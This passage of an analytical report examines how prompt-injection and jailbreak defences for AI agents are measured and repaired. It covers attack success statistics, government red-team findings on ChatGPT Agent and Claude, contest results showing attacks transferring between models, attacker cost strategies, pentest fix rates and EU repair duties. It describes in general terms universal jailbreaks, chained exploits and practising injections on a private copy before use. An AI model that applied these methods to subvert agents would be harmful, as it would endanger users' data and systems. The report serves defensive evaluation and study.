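(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7.2%.

In 40 tests of one agent trained with PIPETTE, an automated search found no successful attack. With 95% confidence, this rules out success rates above about 7%, but a true rate of 5% would still produce the same result about one time in eight. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of this limit, 7.5% in this case. At the same confidence, ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 tests with no successful attack, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

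The calculation treats the 40 attacks as a random sample of the attacks the assistant will face. Someone who studies the assistant and invents a new attack is not sampling at random, so even 3,000 clean tests give no upper bound on that person's chance of success.

### Averages, costs and false alarms

An average over several kinds of attack can hide one that always works. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of injections into the material that models use to write compliance documents, reports that attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 55.8% of the time on average. Attacks meant to falsify information succeeded every time, so an attacker who knows this will use only those.

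Testers can avoid the problem by reporting the worst case, as He and colleagues did when they scored PIPETTE by the most successful of three attacks. But trying another attack can raise the worst-case rate but never lower it, so a low rate may mean that the tester tried few attacks.

The number of attempts before the first success roughly indicates how much effort an attack takes, but researchers often leave out attacks that never succeed. Against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, the search by Nasr and colleagues took a median of 73.5 attempts on the 47% of tasks where it succeeded. On the other 53%, it failed after 800 attempts, so the median over all tasks was above 800.

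Defences also raise false alarms. In a deliberately hard test, OpenAI's monitor for biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent, an agent that browses and runs programs for its user, caught 83.8% of the content it should have blocked. But only 64.7% of what it flagged should have been blocked, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI accepted blocking some harmless requests to catch more of the dangerous ones.

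False alarms matter even more when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 84% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 100 of a million emails are hostile, the detector catches 84 and flags 9,999 honest ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are real, and the employee who checks them will probably soon stop looking closely.

Defences that block legitimate work lower a model's utility. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's tasks with no added defence and 39% with PIGuard. Even with PIGuard, their search for attacks succeeded on 71% of the attacked tasks. Yin and colleagues tested seven defences, including PIGuard, on a small open model and found none that both preserved the model's utility and resisted the PISmith attack.

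An attack can also harm users by disrupting an agent without taking it over. In *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark, attackers took over Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of attacked runs, but the model's task completion rate fell from 75.0% without attacks to 52.6% with them.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates can be compared only if they measure the same thing and the tests measure it accurately. They liken careless use of these rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival with one treatment to three-year survival with another.

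Their main example is a paper on jailbreaks that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. The paper sampled one response to each harmful request for the rival and 392 for its own method, then used a scoring program to pick the most promising of the 392. A request with only a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The paper's method may still be better, but these two success rates aren't enough to show it.

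Chouldechova and colleagues then tried repeating requests without a jailbreak. They put each of 160 requests from another study to an older Llama model 50 times, at a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success, which is close to the 88% scored by the best of 17 jailbreaks in the other study. The comparison is rough because the judges that scored the answers were not identical.

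The requests themselves may be poor tests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity and considered only one a clear violation, so answering the other nine isn't necessarily wrong.

The judge can also make two equally secure systems look different. Suppose attacks on each system truly succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the results for each:

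| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes the judge recognizes | 76% | 90% |
| Failures the judge counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

For System A, the measured rate is 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46%. System B looks much worse only because the judge makes different mistakes with it. The choice of judge can also change results in practice. *INFUSE* reports that 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised according to a model acting as judge, and 15.4% according to a set of fixed rules. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system.

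AI companies' own reports often fail the first condition. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in mid-2026 and found that Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.8 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3. A customer can't rank the three companies' models from those documents. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found another obstacle to ranking models: their order changed when the attacker could carry on a conversation instead of sending a single message.

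### Government testers and repeated repairs

Two government bodies test AI companies' products under voluntary agreements: Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their work with OpenAI in 2025 is one of the better-documented cases of outsiders finding a weakness and the company fixing it.

In July 2025, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), they could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with an injection that took over the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. CAISI would probably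 have underestimated both flaws if it had rated them separately.

OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, while fixing EchoLeak took about four months. The announcement doesn't report the attack success rate after the fix, so it is better evidence of a fast response than of how well the fix withstands variations on the attack.

UK AISI's work on safeguards against biological misuse involved more retesting. From May to August 2025, its testers attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers. By the launch of ChatGPT Agent in July, the testers had found seven universal jailbreaks (methods that work on a wide range of forbidden requests) in four rounds. OpenAI had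 patched all seven and planned to send the updated system back for more tests.

Unlike ordinary attackers, UK AISI's testers could read the monitor's private reasoning and see details of the safeguards, and OpenAI had turned off the system that bans accounts. According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got a real attacker banned.

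The research organization FAR.AI ran a separate 40-hour test over two weeks and found three weaknesses that got past some layers of defence but not all. It judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the system depended heavily on one kind of monitoring.

Anthropic gave both institutes access to its models and jailbreak detector. The institutes found several injections that worked on Claude and a universal jailbreak that evaded detection. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that Anthropic considered the jailbreak so serious that it restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. A patch would have been quicker, but might have stopped only the version the testers reported.

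The cycle of attacks and fixes has continued with new models. In 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 give prohibited answers to every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. UK AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before launch, some within hours. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, says OpenAI blocked the reported attacks but UK AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

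OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement doesn't show how long a skilled outsider would need to find a new jailbreak.

### What the public contests add

In Gray Swan's contest in late 2025, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, the lowest rate of any model tested. In the full results, published as *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that contestants still beat it in 13 of 37 scenarios, and beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas.

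Contestants had some advantages over real attackers. They could see the conversation into which the software would insert their text, they knew exactly which action they had to cause, and they could revise an attack after seeing how the agent responded. But each attempt had to work in a single turn, so they couldn't mislead the agent gradually over several exchanges. Most models also ran without the extra reasoning that many can do before answering. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks happen.

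They also tried attacks that had succeeded against one model on the others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. NIST notes the same pattern in its account of the contest. A test made of attacks on weak models will therefore probably make a strong model look safer than it is. An attacker who beats a strong model also gets an attack that can be used against many others.

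One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models, so a company can't rely on switching suppliers to avoid them.

Fixed collections of attacks go out of date, so Gray Swan repeats the contest. It had run six times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the AI company Reflection. The report also announces a three-week contest with large prizes, in which people attack agents in the software that customers use. Its results should be more informative for buyers, because a product has permissions and filters that a model tested alone lacks.

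Recent models do better on outside tests, though the tests differ too much to rank the models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 10.7% of the time, compared with 89.7% for the weakest of the five models, a small version of Qwen2.5. Four kinds of attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 no more than 5% of the time, so other attacks that worked much more often must account for most of its average.

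Results for the same model can also vary with the task. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When it used a graphical interface, attackers given 200 attempts broke through 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on.

### How strong an attacker must a defence withstand?

Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence isn't robust if any adaptive attack beats it. They borrow the standard from cryptography, where designers assume the attacker knows the system and has plenty of computing power. Encryption is secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform. A defence that a cluster of ordinary AI chips can beat in a day doesn't offer that kind of security. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attackers.

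OpenAI applied a different standard when it released ChatGPT Agent. It acknowledged that someone might find an unknown universal jailbreak after launch, but judged the risk acceptable. It argued that finding one would be hard and that people who tried might lose their accounts or be reported to the police. OpenAI also expected to learn of public jailbreaks quickly and patch them. Microsoft's red team similarly advises making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

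Some of the figures from Nasr and colleagues support the argument that a defense can help by making attacks harder. Spotlighting did not help three of the four models tested, but on GPT-5 Mini it cut the share of tasks where the search succeeded from 75% to 47%. The researchers expect a bigger search would still succeed, but many attackers would move on to an easier target.

The cost argument depends on whether the defender can detect and respond to failed attempts. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has a 1% chance of working and a 5% chance of getting the attacker permanently banned. The attacker then has a 1 / (1 + 5), or about 17%, chance of succeeding before being banned. Without bans, the attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and could keep trying. Bans are less effective if the attacker can easily open new accounts.

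Someone who sends hostile emails to another company's assistant can buy the same assistant, practise on a private mailbox, and send the victim only the version that works. The victim's company never sees the failed attempts. The attacker can then reuse the email against other companies, which lowers the cost per victim. Zhang and colleagues found that their successful attacks on one web agent also worked on others without changes.

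The right standard also depends on the possible harm. A company can reasonably tolerate an occasional bad summary, but not a single leak of its customers' medical records. The stricter standard makes more sense when one successful attack would be that serious and attackers can easily practise. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested meets it, so the company needs a control that still works when the model follows the attacker's instructions, such as keeping the records out of any session in which the agent reads a stranger's email.

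## Test records and interviews: how many recommendations are carried out

Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, publishes figures on how often its customers fix what its testers find. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) reports that customers had resolved only 21% of the serious findings in applications built on language models, compared with 69% of serious findings across all tests. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) reports that the figure for language-model applications had risen to 38.4% a year later, which was still the lowest rate for any kind of test. The rate for APIs, the interfaces that programs use to call one another, was 77.3%.

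### What Cobalt counts

Cobalt's testers record each finding on the company's platform, which tracks the repair. Cobalt removes details that identify customers and passes the records to the Cyentia Institute, a firm that analyzes security data. The institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organizations over five years. The 2025 edition covered ten years, but Cobalt only began testing language-model applications in 2022, so the AI figures in the two editions are probably based on many of the same findings.

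Cobalt's *State of Pentesting 2025* (2025) counts a finding as serious if the likelihood of an attack and the damage it would do are both rated high or very high. About 32% of findings in AI applications met that standard in both years, compared with 12% or 13% across all tests.

It is less clear what counts as "resolved". Under Cobalt's *Finding States*, a page of instructions for customers, a finding becomes "Fixed" when a tester tries the attack again and can't reproduce it. A customer can instead mark it "Accepted Risk" and deliberately leave the flaw in place. The instructions don't specify which of these count as resolved in the published rates. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) describes accepted risks as unresolved, so the 21% probably excludes them. If so, the other 79% includes some flaws that customers chose not to fix, and a few of those choices may have been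 sensible.

Passing a retest is also weaker evidence of a fix for a prompt injection than for an ordinary software flaw, because an injection that still succeeds 10% of the time has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of failing five retests in a row. Some of the AI findings that Cobalt counts as fixed may therefore still be exploitable. Conversely, a company that can't stop an injection may cut off the model's access to private data, which removes most of the danger but might leave the finding open in Cobalt's records.

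The sample leaves out companies that never test their AI products, those that buy tests from Cobalt's competitors, and those that rely entirely on their own red teams. In Cobalt's 2025 survey, a third of respondents said their organizations did not regularly test their AI products. Companies that pay for a test presumably care more about security than those that don't, so the rate for all AI applications may be even lower. Large AI developers with their own red teams may do better. The 2025 report doesn't give the number of AI tests, so it's hard to tell how much of the change between years could be due to chance.

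The rates pool every finding, so companies with many findings count for more. Cobalt's *The State of Pentesting Report* (2026), a post by Wade Baker of the Cyentia Institute, explains that this is why the typical organization fixes 86% of its high-risk findings although the pooled rate is only about 50%. Suppose six companies have ten findings each and fix nine, while four companies have 40 each and fix 12. The typical company fixes 90% of its findings, but the ten companies together fix only 102 of 220, or 46%. Likewise, many companies could be fixing nearly all the findings in their AI applications even though the pooled rate is 38.4%.

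Cobalt's publications are inconsistent about whether that pooled rate of about 50% covers all findings or only the high-risk ones, so for 2026 the comparison with APIs is safer than one with the overall rate. Cobalt also exaggerates slightly when it says that two serious AI findings stay open for every one that a customer fixes. A fix rate of 38.4% leaves about 1.6 open for every one fixed.

### Why the typical repair took longer

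A serious AI finding typically took 19 days to fix in the 2025 figures and 36 days in the 2026 figures. Cobalt considers the increase a good sign. It thinks customers at first fixed only the easy problems and have now moved on to harder ones, which may require redesigning the application, retraining a model or waiting for a supplier.

The kinds of flaws testers found give this some support. In 2024 the most common finding in AI applications was SQL injection (19.4%), which is easier to prevent than prompt injection (11.5%). In the 2026 data, prompt injection accounts for 37.6% of findings, although Cobalt may have sorted them slightly differently. But harder problems would take longer to repair even if customers had not become more ambitious.

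The passage of time could also explain the change. Suppose testers report ten findings on the same day, and the company fixes five of them, after 10, 19, 30, 90 and 200 days, and never fixes the rest. After 60 days, an analyst would see three repairs, a resolution rate of 30% and a median repair time of 19 days. After a year, the analyst would see five repairs, a rate of 50% and a median of 30 days. Both numbers would rise, as Cobalt's did, even though nobody had changed how they work. The effect would be large if many of the AI findings in the 2025 data were recent, which is likely, because companies were adding AI to their products quickly.

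A change in customers could have a similar effect. In the 2025 data for all tests, organizations with more than 5,000 employees took a median of 61 days to resolve serious findings, compared with 27 days for those with 100 or fewer. If more large companies began testing AI products in the second year, the typical repair would take longer. Cobalt has also described the 19-day figure as a mean in one publication and a median in another. A mean from one year can't be compared with a median from the next.

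Cobalt's explanation is plausible, but these figures don't support it any more than they support the simpler ones. A better test would compare findings of the same type and age, for example the share of prompt injections reported each year that customers fixed within 90 days.

Repair times also leave out every finding that nobody fixed. In Cobalt's *Half-Life Tells the Whole Remediation Story*, Baker calls them overly optimistic for that reason and prefers the half-life. This is the time it takes to fix half of all findings, including those still open. Across all tests in the 2025 report, serious findings had a typical repair time of 50 days but a half-life of 104 days. For findings of every severity, the typical repair time was 67 days and the half-life was 3.2 years. The difference should be large for AI applications too. If 36 days is the median repair time and customers fixed 38.4% of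 serious findings, they fixed only about 19% of serious findings within 36 days.

Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's chief technology officer, blames the low rate largely on flaws inside the models, which an application's owner often can't fix. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, he advises companies to block the model's access to data rather than wait for the supplier. In one of Cobalt's cases, testers tricked a financial company's fraud-detection model into revealing customers' personal details and the structure of the database. The repair included limiting the model to the data fields it needed. The company could do this without changing the model, so being unable to fix a model is not a good reason to leave a finding like this open.

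### Deadlines that leaders think they meet

Many companies set deadlines for repairs, often seven days for high-risk findings. Cobalt's 2026 survey asked 450 security professionals, half executives and half practitioners, whether their organizations consistently met these deadlines. Among executives, 57% said yes, compared with 15% of practitioners, who do the work. In Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026), 77% of practitioners and 37% of executives called meeting the deadlines a struggle.

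The test records fit the practitioners' answers better, since the median organization took 39 days to resolve high-risk findings. The survey covers repairs of all kinds, so the gap between executives and practitioners could be wider or narrower for AI. The two groups may also have worked at different companies, with the executives at better-run ones, but the companies would have to differ greatly to explain a gap of 42 percentage points. More likely, bad news about repairs doesn't reach the people who could assign more staff to them.

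### How organizations stop a finding

Cobalt's records show that a finding stayed open but not what happened in the meetings about it. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, including company testers, outside contractors, engineers, a product manager and university researchers. The researchers found them through professional networks and social media, then asked them to recommend others. Most interviews lasted 26 to 102 minutes. The researchers labelled the transcripts passage by passage, using 266 labels, and grouped the labels into broader themes.

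Most participants tested for harmful content, such as bias, misinformation or banned terms, so their experience may not fully apply to stolen data or excessive permissions. More than half had under a year of experience. The study can't show how common any problem is, and it mostly presents the testers' perspective, but it describes several ways a finding can be lost before it enters a record like Cobalt's.

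Testing often came too late. Eleven participants said it began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. At that stage, fixing a flaw in the basic design can be expensive and delay the launch, so managers have a reason to resist the finding. One contractor's team tested AI software for weather prediction and found a way to pause the sensors and get into the systems behind the product. The defenders had no way to repair the flaw. According to the contractor, leaders were furious, ordered the team to stop attacking and wanted the defenders to win. Another participant recalled a boss hinting, on the fifth day of a test, that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

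The red teams also had little power. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Microsoft's red team also leaves fixes to product teams, but a well-known team at a large company probably has more influence than four interns.

Ren and colleagues call the second problem "organizational mediocracy", meaning that a company fixes only enough to avoid punishment. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety, because regulators were unlikely to single it out. A tester on a government chatbot received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and tried to get the chatbot to produce them. A fix that only blocked those terms would pass the test, even if the chatbot had other problems.

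The third problem, inertia, keeps testers from finding weaknesses in the first place. Testers who work closely with developers may start to look only where the developers expect trouble. One manager told testers to avoid any strategy already described online, because the engineers "would have fixed it already". That assumption is risky because customers leave most serious AI findings unresolved. Avoiding known strategies also rules out the retests that would show whether a repair had worked.

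These accounts also show that a resolution rate means little without some idea of how freely the testers could work. A company that stops a test early, or has testers check only for banned words, will have fewer findings to fix and may report a higher rate.

Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, while changes are still easy to make. The figures in Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) are consistent with this advice. Organizations with a continuous testing program resolved 45% of critical findings in under three days, compared with 10% for those that tested mainly to comply with rules. But organizations that test continuously may also have more engineers or newer software, and Cobalt sells continuous testing. Neither source reports an experiment in which some companies moved their tests earlier and others did not.

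### The charge of security theater

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues published *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a review subtitled "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" Security theater is a measure that looks protective but makes nobody safer. According to Ren and colleagues, the review found that a lack of clear guidelines and reporting standards was undermining red teaming. It recommended that organizations define the goals of a test, match them to realistic threats, and plan what to do afterward, including disclosure and repair.

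Later work has answered the first part of this criticism best. Guidance from OWASP and Japan's AI Safety Institute now covers how to choose threats, define success and report what was left untested.

OpenAI's work with government testers in 2025 is better evidence that tests can lead to repairs. It produced fixes within days and further rounds of attack, so it is hard to dismiss as theater. Cobalt's figures suggest that such a response is unusual, at least among its customers. "Theater" does seem a fair description when a boss tells the red team to let the defenders win, as interviewees told Ren and colleagues.

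Disclosure has improved least. Ren and colleagues note that companies have strong reasons to keep results private, because bad results can damage their reputation. Cobalt removes its customers' names before analysis, so buyers can't use its figures to check whether a particular supplier fixes what its testers find. A supplier could publish the number of serious findings, the share it fixed and the share still present on retest without revealing how any of the attacks worked.

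### When the law requires a repair

Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to mitigate "systemic risks" as well as assess them, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. These are, roughly, large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement could begin a year later and include demands for information and model recalls.

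A code of practice describes one way to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs the code must identify the systemic risks from its model, analyze each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must complete this process before putting the model on the market. Signatories also commit to using the result to decide whether to go ahead with the model.

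The code is voluntary, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company may withdraw its signature at any time. A company that withdrew would still have the duty under the AI Act and would have to show in some other way that it complies.

This is a duty to repair, but a narrow one. It applies to risks that the developer considers unacceptable under criteria it writes itself, though it must justify those criteria and notify the EU's AI Office of the framework that contains them. The code allows the developer to leave a red team's finding unfixed if the finding doesn't make a systemic risk unacceptable.

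The chapter also covers very few companies. Its chairs assumed when drafting it that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to meet these obligations. It applies to models, not to the products that other companies build with them, so it probably doesn't cover most of Cobalt's customers. If a test shows that a company's email assistant leaks confidential files because its permissions are too broad, this chapter doesn't require the company to narrow them, though other EU laws might.
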